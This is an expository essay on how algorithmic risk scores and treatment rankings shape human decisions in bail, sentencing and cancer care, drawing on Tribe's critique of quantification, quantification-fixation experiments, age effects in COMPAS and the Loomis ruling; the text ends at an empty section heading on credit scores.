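# How automated advice changes what people weigh in a decision, and whether human oversight protects moral judgement

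## How a machine's output enters a human decision

Algorithmic decision support gives an official or professional the output of a statistical model but leaves the final decision to them. Judges get such output when they set bail, loan officers when they review an application, and therapists when they decide whether a patient needs to be in hospital. The model usually estimates one thing, such as the chance that a defendant will miss trial or that a borrower will default. The decision almost always depends on more than that, since jail takes away a defendant's liberty and a poor family refused a loan may be left with a leaking roof. Researchers in law, economics and computer science disagree about how people weigh these other considerations once they have the model's estimate.

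Much of the research concerns bail in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail, at home, or at home under conditions such as cash bail or electronic monitoring. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), which draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts, reports that nearly five million jailed defendants go through these hearings each year. Court staff there said a hearing could take from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and the most common answer was five minutes. Only twelve US jurisdictions used a pretrial risk tool at the turn of the century. By 2022, eleven states used one statewide, and 228 counties in other states also used one.

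In Kentucky in 2011, judges made pretrial decisions over the phone. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, completed a checklist of twelve questions, added up the points and told the judge only whether the risk was low, moderate or high, not the total. The judge ruled within a few minutes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points, the lack of a settled local address adds two, and a prior felony conviction adds one. Totals up to 5 are low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. None of the twelve questions is about what a stay in jail would do to the defendant.

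A risk score is a tool's estimate or ranking of how likely a bad outcome is, with no advice on what to do. Kentucky's tool gives the score as one of three levels, and others give a number from 1 to 10 or a probability.

### The prediction step and the decision step

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, divide a decision like the Kentucky judge's into two steps. In the prediction step, the judge estimates the risk from the facts of the case and the score, if there is one. This estimate, the judge's perceived risk, may differ from the score. In the decision step, the judge weighs perceived risk against everything else that matters and decides what to do. Anyone can later check a prediction against what happened, but the decision step has no similar check, because it trades goals off against each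 other and people disagree about the right trade-off.

The considerations that compete with risk in the decision step are mostly moral ones:

- liberty, which detention takes away from someone whom no court has convicted
- desert, or what a person's conduct merits
- mercy, a reason to be gentler than desert allows
- need, as when a loan applicant has nowhere else to turn
- equality between people and between groups
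- duties owed to the person affected, such as hearing them out

Risk is a moral consideration too, because a judge who jails someone to prevent an assault is protecting a possible victim. The main difference between risk and the other moral considerations is that a tool measures risk.

How many of these considerations matter depends on the decision. Bail involves relatively few. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) describes the bail judge's legal aim as narrow and measurable (release most defendants, keep misconduct low), whereas judges must also balance retribution and mercy in sentencing. Still, the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) that detention before trial must be a "carefully limited exception" to liberty, which The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* reads as requiring a clear legal standard. Green and Chen also consider the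 defendant's ability to prepare a defence and the hardship to families. Their other example is a government home-improvement loan, where the risk of default competes with the aim of helping low-income applicants who cannot get affordable credit from a bank.

The weight of a consideration is how much a given change in it affects the final decision. If a ten-point rise in perceived risk makes a judge much more likely to detain a defendant, while learning that the defendant cares for a small child makes almost no difference, then risk has a large weight and caring for the child has a small one. Crowding out happens when a consideration loses weight because something has made another one more prominent, without anyone deciding that it should. A legislature that tells judges to care more about public safety also shifts the weights, but it does so openly, and voters can object.

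### A threshold for detention

A simple formula shows where a tool can act on all this. Let r be the risk that the defendant will commit misconduct if released, H the harm of that misconduct, and C the harm of detention. Release exposes other people to an expected harm of r × H. Detention prevents that harm at a cost of C. So the judge should detain when

r × H > C, or equivalently when r > C/H.

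The threshold is C/H. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same rule by measuring the cost of detention in units of crime prevented. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example in which preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, so the judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime.

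Data on reoffending cannot determine C/H, and the law does not set it either. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2022) notes that US doctrine allows detention when the interest in safety outweighs the interest in liberty, but does not explain how to compare the two. Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to imagine themselves as both the crime victim and the detainee. The median respondent rated a day in jail as bad as a burglary, and a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. By those ratings, a month in jail (C) is as bad as the aggravated assault it is meant to prevent (H), so the threshold is 100%. Yet in the highest risk group of one widely used tool, only 2.5% of defendants are rearrested for a violent offence within a month. Anyone who defends much more detention than this threshold allows must either reject the survey's valuations or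 give the detainee's welfare less weight than the victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that current practice gives the detainee's welfare less weight.

Judges can easily underestimate the harm of detention. McKay describes a 2018 Kentucky case in which a judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

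The formula used by Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumes that every violent crime does equal harm, that detention harms every defendant equally, and that only immediate effects count. The second assumption leaves out much of what mercy and need are about, because jail is worse for a defendant who will lose a job or who is a child's only carer. Letting C vary from person to person would fix this by giving each defendant their own threshold. It would not answer the deeper objection that the state may never jail a responsible adult merely to prevent a future crime. Stevenson and Mayson grant that many thoughtful people hold this view, which rules out putting any value on liberty in the formula.

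### Beliefs, weights and the cost of being wrong

Suppose a judge puts the harm of detention at C = 35 and the harm of misconduct at H = 100, so the threshold for detaining someone is a 35% risk of misconduct. The judge reads the file, thinks the risk is 40%, and detains the defendant.

If a risk score then lowers the judge's estimate to 30%, below the 35% threshold, the judge orders release. The score has changed the decision by changing what the judge believes about the risk, which is the effect its designers usually intend.

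But suppose that seeing a score for misconduct also draws the judge's attention to misconduct, so that the judge now counts its harm as 140. The threshold falls to 35/140, or 25%. The perceived risk is still 30%, so the judge detains after all. The score has changed the judge's weights as well as beliefs, and the change in weights has cancelled the benefit of the better prediction.

Some tools also give a recommendation, which is explicit advice to take a particular action. A human decision that departs from it is an override. Advice can also affect a decision by changing the consequences of being wrong. Suppose the tool recommends release, and detaining against that advice carries a personal penalty k for the judge, perhaps an awkward review or a bad headline. The judge now detains only when r × H exceeds C + k. With H back at 100 and k at 10, the threshold is 45%, so a judge who still believes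 the risk is 40% will release. The advice has changed what the judge personally stands to lose, but not the judge's view of what jail does to the defendant or what crime does to a victim.

The flat cost k is a simplification. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the extra cost as falling only when departing from the advice turns out to be a mistake. With the same numbers, the threshold then shifts less. If the advice is to release, wrongly detaining someone costs 35 + 10 = 45, wrongly releasing someone costs 100 − 35 = 65, and the threshold is 45/(45 + 65), or about 41%. Advice to detain lowers the threshold to about 32% if a release that goes wrong against that advice costs the judge an extra 10. McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such costs. Institutions may audit or punish people who depart from advice, and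 people dislike losses relative to a reference point, which the recommendation sets.

As McKay notes, only lenient mistakes are visible. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial. Judges therefore have a personal reason to be harsh, even without algorithmic advice. Advice to release can offset this. In the model in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a judge who follows such advice shares the blame with whoever wrote it if the defendant offends.

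These three channels (beliefs, weights and the cost of being wrong) are hard to tell apart from outside. Green and Chen discuss an earlier experiment in which 83 law students passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk score raised the sentence for a high-risk defendant and lowered it for a low-risk one. The students may have given risk more weight, or they may only have revised their estimates of it. A score can also change a judge's beliefs and weights without changing the decision. In the illustration above, the judge with no score detains, and so does the judge whose beliefs and weights have both shifted, so comparing their decisions would show no effect. To separate the channels, a researcher needs to know how risky the judge thought the defendant was with and without the score, which courts do not record.

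Green and Chen also distinguish two ways people can come to give risk more weight. People may become more reluctant to take a chance at every level of perceived risk, or they may react more sharply as perceived risk rises. The general reluctance harms a low-risk defendant, but the sharper reaction may not. Green and Chen's experiment found one pattern for loans and the other for bail.

People do not always revise their beliefs as neatly as from 40% to 30%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to qualitative advice from an opaque algorithm, suggests that they may stick to their earlier view and react differently to advice that confirms it than to advice that contradicts it.

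Advice can also change how hard a person looks at the case. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker for whom gathering more information takes effort, and shows that advice can make the final decision worse by discouraging a search that was worth making. This might matter in the Utah courts described in *Triage Score* (2026), where judges made the first release decision from paper files, without a live hearing, and chose how much of the defendant's criminal history to look up online. A judge who stops reading early because the score looks decisive may miss facts that would have called for mercy.

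### From no algorithm to no human

Albright orders decision systems from least to most reliant on algorithms. At one end, the human decides with no algorithmic information. Further along, the human sees a prediction, and then a prediction with a recommendation. At the other end, a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome without a human. Studies of whether an algorithm could outperform judges compare the two ends, so they provide little evidence about what a judge will do when given a score.

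Kentucky judges received only predictions until June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, but the law added a threshold. About 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had been waiving money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match existing practice would have set the cut-off at 4 rather than 14. The predictions would be the same with either cut-off, so a recommendation already includes someone's judgement about what to do. Albright used the change to isolate the effect of the advice and found that the recommendation itself made judges more lenient.

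In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment produces three risk scores. A set formula combines these with factors such as local resources and the county's tolerance of misconduct to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The judge gets a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history, and may accept, modify or ignore the advice (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

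That freedom is a form of human oversight, which means that a person can check, change or reject what an automated system proposes. Under the 2011 law, a Kentucky judge could override the recommendation with little effort, by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), note that the power to override is widely regarded as essential to using risk scores responsibly. But having that power does not guarantee that a person exercises judgement. They may instead show automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong.

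The setting also limits what a tool can change. Albright contrasts bail with allocating housing to homeless people, where the number of homes is fixed and a score can only reorder the queue. A bail judge has no quota, so a change in how the judge weighs the factors in a case can alter how many people go to jail as well as which ones.

### Three views

One view is that people give less weight to whatever a tool does not measure. On this view, a risk score leads people to give more weight to risk and less to liberty, mercy or need, even though nobody chose this as a policy.

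Many officials who adopt these tools believe that giving a human the final say keeps moral considerations in the decision. They reason that the tool improves the prediction but leaves the decision to someone who can consider the whole situation of the person being judged and overrule the advice.

On the third view, shifting the weights is often an improvement, because much of what sways unaided people is error, prejudice or fear of blame. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found that judges tend to treat noise as information. They also warned that a judge may properly pursue a goal that the algorithm does not measure (an omitted payoff).

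## The view that tools crowd out what they do not measure

The worry that numbers push other considerations aside is older than risk scores. In *Trial by Mathematics*, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe (1971) attacked a proposal to let jurors calculate the probability of guilt with a formula. Among other dangers, Tribe warned of the "dwarfing of soft variables", in which people with a powerful method for handling numbers apply it to whatever comes as a number and leave out what nobody can count. People who think risk scores crowd out mercy or need make much the same argument. They also argue that a single score can hide a consideration that points both ways, and that the goal a tool's designers chose tends to become the goal of everyone who uses it.

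### The palm print

The proposal came from Finkelstein and Fairley, a legal scholar and a statistician. They imagined a murder trial in which someone has killed a woman with a knife. Her boyfriend had been violent towards her before, and a palm print on the knife resembles his. An expert testifies that one person in a thousand has a print like that. Finkelstein and Fairley thought jurors would not know what to make of this figure. They suggested that each juror first use the other evidence alone to estimate the probability that the boyfriend did it, then look up the revised probability in a table. The table would be calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

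Let p be the juror's starting probability that the defendant did the killing, and f the share of people with a matching print. If the killer is certain to leave a print, and an innocent man's print can only match by coincidence, then the probability that the defendant did the killing, given the print, is

p / (p + f × (1 − p)).

A juror who starts at 25% gets 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75), which is 99.7%.

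Tribe pointed out that both assumptions are wrong. A killer may wear gloves or wipe the handle, so there is some chance, g, that a guilty defendant leaves no matching print. An innocent man's print may also be on the knife because the knife is his and the real killer planted it. Call the chance of a frame-up F. The formula becomes

(1 − g) × p / ((1 − g) × p + (f + F) × (1 − p)).

If g and F are both 10%, the same juror gets a probability of 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.101 × 0.75), or about 75%, that the defendant did it.

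Almost all of the drop comes from the possibility of a frame-up. Allowing for gloves alone would leave the probability at 99.7%. With a 10% chance of a frame-up, the rarity of the print hardly matters. If one person in a hundred had such a print, rather than one in a thousand, the probability would fall only from 75% to 73%. So the expert has measured something that makes very little difference, and nobody has any data on the chance of a frame-up, which matters most. Tribe also gives a case with a more common print and a 25% chance of a frame-up, where the correction lowers the probability from 77% to 47%. That would change the result in a civil trial, where the standard is "more likely than not".

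Tribe thought the convenience of the simpler formula had led Finkelstein and Fairley to overlook the possibility that the culprit wore gloves. Elsewhere in their article, they did allow for one palm leaving prints that look different, which a laboratory can measure. Tribe argued that if the formula could distract its own expert advocates, jurors would have little chance of noticing what it left out.

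Tribe went further, arguing that using some numbers can be worse than using none. Jurors who put numbers on only half of what matters will give that half too much weight, so their verdicts may not become more accurate, even if good numbers for everything would make them so. A juror with no chart, who thinks "it's probably him, but anyone could have planted his knife", might well end up nearer to 75% than a juror who reads 99.7% off a chart. Tribe compared this to the economic theory of the second best, under which satisfying more of the conditions for the best outcome may make things worse when one of them cannot be met.

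Even a correct figure would bear only on who used the knife. Murder also requires a certain state of mind, and nobody can count intentions the way they count palm prints. A judge can remind the jurors of this, but Tribe thought each juror's "eyes are likely to return quickly to that imposing number on the board." On this account, mathematical evidence shifts jurors' attention from intent to identity. Tribe admitted that special jury instructions could correct this problem more easily than the others, and that defendants who deny committing the act rarely dispute intent as well.

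Tribe's examples only partly support the claim that tools crowd out moral considerations. Whether the defendant was framed is a question of fact, so it belongs to the prediction step. A juror who forgets about it makes a bad estimate but doesn't give any moral consideration less weight. Intent is closer to the point, because it affects how much punishment a person deserves. But extending the argument from the palm print to a bail judge who forgets about liberty means assuming that people overlook values that are hard to count just as they overlook facts that are hard to count. That seems plausible, but Tribe had no data on how jurors behave. The only data in the exchange came from an informal survey by Finkelstein and Fairley, which suggested the opposite problem. Most of their respondents estimated lower probabilities than the formula did, so if anything they gave the statistic too little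 weight.

### Experiments on quantification

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) found that people tended to favour the option that was better on whatever was given as a number, a tendency the researchers call quantification fixation. The paper reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In the typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect, and the researchers randomly varied which respect appeared as a number and which appeared in words, icons or bars. There are good psychological reasons to expect numbers to carry less weight, since stories are more vivid than statistics and many people dislike arithmetic. The researchers suspected that choices are different because choosing means comparing, and numbers are very easy to compare.

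The promotion experiment is the most useful here because it shows what people chose when neither side had the advantage. Two thousand participants imagined being a manager choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance through the ranks (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay with the company (90% against 70%). Depending on the group, participants saw these figures as percentages or as phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". A key gave the exact percentage each phrase stood for.

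| What participants saw as a number | Share choosing the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

Putting a number on only one side changed what people wanted. When advancement alone was given as a number, support for the engineer more likely to advance rose by 11 to 16 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The difference between "both" and "neither" was not statistically significant, so numbers as such did not change what people wanted, which is why some people propose putting numbers on both sides as a remedy.

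This looks like a change in weights rather than beliefs, because everyone had the same information about the engineers and the key left little room for reading "likely" as anything other than 70%. The change also seems to happen without people deciding to make it. In a restaurant experiment, participants traded off price against travel time, and again favoured whichever restaurant did better on the quantified attribute. Chang and colleagues then showed the same choice to a separate group and asked which attribute was more important. Cost was chosen by 72.4% of those who saw cost as a number and 76.4% of those who saw travel time as a number. That gap is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction to the choices. This comes close to crowding out, but it is only one experiment, and the people who rated importance were not the people who had chosen between the restaurants.

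The researchers' explanation is that people rely on whatever is easiest to compare. They tested this with a choice between two proposed parks, one with a larger benefit to the community and one that was more efficient. When the scores were easy to read (75/100 against 25/100), 84.1% chose the park with the larger benefit if benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did if efficiency was. Other participants saw the same scores as awkward fractions (51/68 and 23/92). Among them, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so presenting benefit as a number no longer made people more likely to choose the park with the larger benefit.

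The effect persisted when participants had money at stake. In one experiment, they hired a worker for a trivia game and earned money for each of the worker's correct answers. They saw the worker's results on a maths test and on a test of judging angles, one as a number and the other as a bar. The maths result was the better guide to trivia performance, and participants earned 6% less when the angles result was the number. But quantification fixation need not do harm. When the maths result was the number, participants gave the extra attention to the better guide. Similarly, if risk is the most important thing in a bail decision, a tool that makes judges attend to it more may improve the decision, which is part of what defenders of these tools believe.

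None of the 21 experiments involved an AI tool, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a version where the number comes from a model. Some features of real decisions would probably make the effect bigger. Chang's participants saw a bar or a phrase for the attribute with no number, whereas a risk score often comes with no information about what jail would do to the defendant. The effect also appeared when people decided whether to book a single hotel, which is closer to ruling on one defendant than choosing between two hotels is.

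Other features would make the effect smaller. Some tools, like Kentucky's, give judges a word instead of a number, and people in Chang's experiments gave less weight to words than to numbers. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the effect might vanish or reverse when people make moral trade-offs, because many people find it distasteful to quantify moral considerations and may deliberately rely on whatever isn't expressed in numbers. They did not test this. The best experimental evidence for crowding out therefore comes from choices about hotels, promotions and charities, and we can only guess whether it carries over to decisions about mercy.

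### Youth in a single score

A tool can also weaken a consideration that it does measure, if that consideration counts both for and against a decision. Young people commit more crimes than older people, so youth raises predicted risk, but it also lowers blame. The US Supreme Court relied on the lesser culpability of the young when it abolished the death penalty for offenders under 18 and when it struck down mandatory life sentences without parole for them. Many sentencing laws treat youth as a reason for leniency well past 18. A judge who has to consider both risk and desert should therefore count youth both for and against leniency, and decide which matters more in each case.

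Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, argue that a risk score makes it much harder for a judge to weigh a defendant's youth, because the judge cannot see how much of the score is due to age. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use for bail, sentencing and parole, and whose exact formula its maker keeps secret. They tested how well each of seven factors explained the scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in the score for violent reoffending. The current charge and the defendant's entire criminal record, juvenile and adult, together explained only about 20%. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds.

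Some of this effect may be indirect, because COMPAS also draws on education and work history, which vary with age and which Stevenson and Slobogin could not observe. They note that this makes little difference to a young defendant, who gets the higher score either way. Age explains less of the COMPAS score for reoffending in general (27%).

COMPAS is not unusual in how heavily it weighs youth. Stevenson and Slobogin compared eight other instruments by asking how many points a defendant gets for being 18 instead of 50. In the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that judges in Dane County see, being 18 adds as many points as three or more previous violent convictions. On Virginia's worksheet for drug offences it adds 8 points, while three previous adult felony convictions add 5. But designers choose whether to count age, and a few widely used tools leave it out. *Young and Dangerous*, a later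 law review comment on the same problem, found almost no other scholarship on it.

Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants. James is 18 and faces a charge of marijuana possession. He has another marijuana charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault, has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. COMPAS could easily give both the same violence score. The score might be right, because violent crime falls so steeply with age that the two may be equally likely to commit a violent offence. But James's score comes mostly from his age, while Carl's comes from things he chose to do.

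A judge who knows only that James is "high risk" can go wrong in two ways. The judge may not realise that James's youth has already counted against him, and so may not consider whether it should also count in his favour. Or the judge may take "high risk" as a judgement of James's character. Courts often conflate danger with bad character, and the Supreme Court has said that evidence of danger almost inevitably harms a jury's view of a defendant's character.

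Suppose the judge would add six months to James's sentence for the extra risk that comes with youth, and subtract six because, at 18, he is less to blame. These adjustments cancel out. If the judge then adds three months because "high-risk offender" sounds like a bad person, James serves three extra months because he is young. His youth has counted against his character as well as for it, and few people would think that fair, since nobody can help being young.

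The same could happen with mental illness, which raises many risk scores but which courts usually treat as a reason for leniency. It could also happen with addiction, unemployment or a lack of schooling if the judge thinks hard circumstances reduce blame. It matters less in bail hearings, where the judge is not supposed to decide what anyone deserves.

Stevenson and Slobogin have good evidence about what goes into the scores but much less about what judges do with them. They cite a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the state's risk tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Many of these judges probably did not know how heavily it counted age. But a judge can see that a defendant is 18 without knowing the formula, and Virginia judges did go easier on young defendants than the tool advised.

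### Ranking treatments by survival

Designers who build a tool to rank options must choose what to rank them by. People who use the tool may then treat that criterion as the purpose of the decision, even if they would have chosen a different one.

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) makes this argument about Watson for Oncology, a system IBM developed with cancer specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson took a patient's details from the medical record and listed treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. It ordered them by statistics on disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without signs of the cancer. Doctors could look up each treatment's side effects, such as vomiting and anaemia, but these did not determine the order.

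Many patients want to live as long as possible, but some would give up some time to avoid severe side effects. Suppose treatment A gives a patient 30 months on average, with constant nausea, and treatment B gives 24 months with few side effects. Someone who thinks a month of nausea is worth 70% of a good month would value A at 21 good months and B at 24, and should choose B, but a list ordered by survival would put A first. Chang and colleagues mention this choice as one where they would expect quantification fixation, because length of life is naturally expressed as a number and quality of life is not.

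McDougall objects that the ranking reflects a generic value, long life, when it should reflect the patient's values, and that it does not look like a value judgement at all. A doctor and patient who see a treatment in green may take it to be the right answer, though the computer has ranked the treatments for someone who cares about survival above everything else.

McDougall thinks the patient's values should produce the ranking. Here they come in only as a reaction to it, even if the patient says no to A, explains what matters to them, and settles on B with the doctor. The order may well matter. If people count losses from whatever the tool recommends, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest, a patient who starts from A will see B as giving up six months, while one who starts from B would see A as taking on two and a half years of nausea.

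In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci doubted that Watson threatens patients' autonomy, because it gives advice and the doctor and patient still make the decision. Doctors have always given patients ranked options, so if this is a threat to autonomy, it existed long before computers. Di Nucci also thought that software could take account of a patient's values better than an overworked oncologist could. But if the patient's wishes go into the calculation, Di Nucci added, the advice is no longer purely medical, and it may be hard for anyone to tell which part is evidence and which part is preference.

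This last point seems right, and it means there is no neutral way to build such a list, because any ranking needs a criterion. A list that leaves out the patient's values still ranks by one value, survival. A tool could avoid this by estimating survival and side effects separately without ranking anything, but it would then be a different kind of tool.

The line between advice and decision is also less clear than Di Nucci's reply suggests. *Ethics of medical AI*, a later chapter by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, notes that Watson supported doctors by answering the same question they were trying to answer. Hospitals could therefore give it hardly any say, let it decide, or do something in between. The chapter says researchers assessed Watson mostly by checking whether it agreed with oncologists, which it did in 83% of cases in one study. A test like that would not detect the problem McDougall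 describes, because if Watson and the oncologists both put survival first, they would agree perfectly about a patient who wanted something else.

Language models can now take in a patient's wishes in ordinary words, so Di Nucci's hope is easier to test than it was in 2019. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that four families of models all changed their recommendations when given explicit statements of what a patient valued. Often, however, a model's written reasoning mentioned the patient's preferences, but the numbers in its recommendation moved less than they should have. Some models also leaned towards different goals than others before anyone told them what the patient wanted, so a hospital that picks a model is also picking a default set of values, probably without knowing it.

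The findings give some support to both sides. The newer systems can respond to individual values, as Di Nucci expected, but they still have defaults that users cannot see, as McDougall feared. A patient who reads that the model has considered their wish to avoid side effects may be less likely to question the recommendation than a patient who got a plain list. But the study measured what models recommend. The crowding-out view also depends on doctors and patients going along with the defaults, which the study did not measure.

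### Neglect without a tool

One objection to this view is that people also neglect relevant considerations without automated advice. McDougall accepts that few doctors consistently try to involve patients in decisions, and that fewer still adjust treatment to the patient's preferences. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which introduces a way of measuring values from choices between medically reasonable treatments, notes that physicians' decisions often do not match the priorities they profess. In sentencing, Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies of age and sentence length that predates most of the recent spread of risk tools. Older offenders got longer sentences in 40% of the studies, and younger offenders did in 57%. If youth is supposed to be a reason for leniency, many judges were overlooking it without an algorithm's influence.

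Evidence for this view must show that a tool makes people neglect what it leaves out more than they otherwise would. The promotion experiment meets this standard because it compares people who saw one number with people who saw none. The arguments about youth and about treatment rankings show how a consideration could get lost, but they do not meet the standard yet because they do not compare the same decisions with and without the tool.

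Someone who holds the crowding-out view could answer that the two kinds of neglect differ because individual judges vary. One judge overlooks a defendant's youth and another is moved by it, so a young defendant at least has a chance of finding a sympathetic court. If every judge in a state gets scores from the same formula, the scores may push them all in the same direction. That is a fair point, but uniformity also makes the problem easier for outsiders to find. Stevenson and Slobogin were able to use public records to estimate how much age matters in a secret formula, which would be far harder to do for an individual judge. Tribe made a similar point about the palm print, where the mathematics that had misled Finkelstein and Fairley also let him show exactly where they had gone wrong, and by how much.

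Tribe was writing about jurors and conceded in a footnote that the argument might not apply to everyone. A professional body with the skill and time to understand mathematical methods better could perhaps avoid giving numbers too much weight. This exception matters because nearly everyone who uses risk scores and treatment rankings is a professional.

Bail judges have very little time, and skill may not be enough. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues gave a representative sample of 602 Americans a short test of numerical ability and asked how comfortable they were with numbers. People who did well on the test were just as prone to quantification fixation as people who did badly, and people who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to it. The experiment did not study judges or doctors, who also have years of practice at the particular decisions they make. But it suggests that training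 people to be at ease with statistics could make the problem worse, unless the training also covers what the statistics leave out.

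## The view that a human decision-maker keeps moral considerations in play

Many officials who give a person the final say expect the machine to estimate a fact, which machines often do better than people. They expect the person to judge how much that fact matters and to consider whatever the estimate leaves out.

The judge in the earlier illustration puts the harm of detention at 35 and the harm of misconduct at 100, and so detains anyone whose risk is above 35%. A tool puts a defendant's risk at 40%. The judge then learns that the defendant is the only carer for a small child, and raises the harm of detention to 50. This raises the threshold to 50%, so the judge orders release. On this view, the tool did not need a question about children because the judge could take the child into account.

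The argument holds only if judges are free to depart from the score and use that freedom when it matters. A legislature can guarantee the freedom, but whether judges use it is a psychological question. People who think tools crowd out moral considerations doubt that judges will use it. They expect some judges who see "40%" to leave the harm of detention at 35 without ever having decided that the child does not count.

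### Why the decider should be a person

A person can recognise a reason on first hearing it, whereas a checklist covers only the reasons its designers expected. Designers could add a question about children, but sooner or later a defendant would have a reason nobody had thought to list, such as a child's operation on Thursday.

Some legal theorists add that people deserve a hearing even when it would not change the result. Lon Fuller, in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), held that a court's decision is distinctive because the affected person takes part in it by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. Taking part in this way means little if the decision-maker cannot be persuaded. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves.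 A formula cannot meet this condition because, unlike a judge, it could never be a defendant.

Someone also has to answer for the result. If Keith White asks why he spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail, the judge can give reasons or admit a mistake.

Language models weaken part of this case. A model that reads about Thursday's operation may well change its recommendation, as the models in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* did when given statements of what a patient valued. People can dispute whether this counts as hearing a reason, but humans are no longer alone in being able to respond to something that was not on the list. Language models do less to weaken the argument about answering for the result, because a model has no office to lose and owes the defendant nothing.

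The philosophical case is also for a person who listens to the defendant and then decides, which is more than most oversight provides. An official who skims a file and approves the machine's answer has not listened to the defendant, and a judge with five minutes for each hearing may not have listened much either.

### A sentencing score in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on the subject is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the report, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation, and imposed sentences totalling six years in prison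 and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, partly because the formula was secret and nobody outside the company could check it. The justices disagreed. They reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal record that went into the score, and that more information helps a judge fit a sentence to the individual. They accepted that COMPAS predicts how groups behave, and that a sentence based mainly on a group prediction might not be individual enough. They expected judges to deal with this by using their discretion, just as Wisconsin's corrections department already expected its staff to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool did not take into account.

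They also limited how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

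Loomis comes closer to requiring moral judgement than the European rules described below. The justices noted that sentencing also serves retribution and deterrence, which COMPAS was not designed to address, so deciding what an offender deserves remains the judge's job. But the warnings mostly concern accuracy and proper use, and none covers the possibility that an offender's youth raised the score and is also a reason for leniency.

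The safeguards are also easy to satisfy. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. That may well be true, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. But a judge could sincerely report that a score made no difference when it did, because people may not know what has influenced them. In the restaurant experiment by Chang and colleagues, numbers shifted people's choices but not their stated priorities.

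The "independent" reasons also overlap with the score. According to the manufacturer's guide, which the justices cited, COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. A judge who cites a long record and then takes a high COMPAS score as confirmation is partly counting the record twice. The ban on using scores to decide who goes to prison is also hard to apply, because the same ruling lets judges use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison. A defendant can therefore go to prison partly for lack of a low score.

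Two justices who agreed with the result wanted more clarity. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS, weighing it with other factors, but may not rely on it. That distinction depends on how much weight the judge gave the tool, which nobody can observe from a single sentencing decision. Justice Abrahamson made a more practical proposal, which was to require judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. This would give an appeal court reasoning to examine.

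### Credit scores and the right to a human

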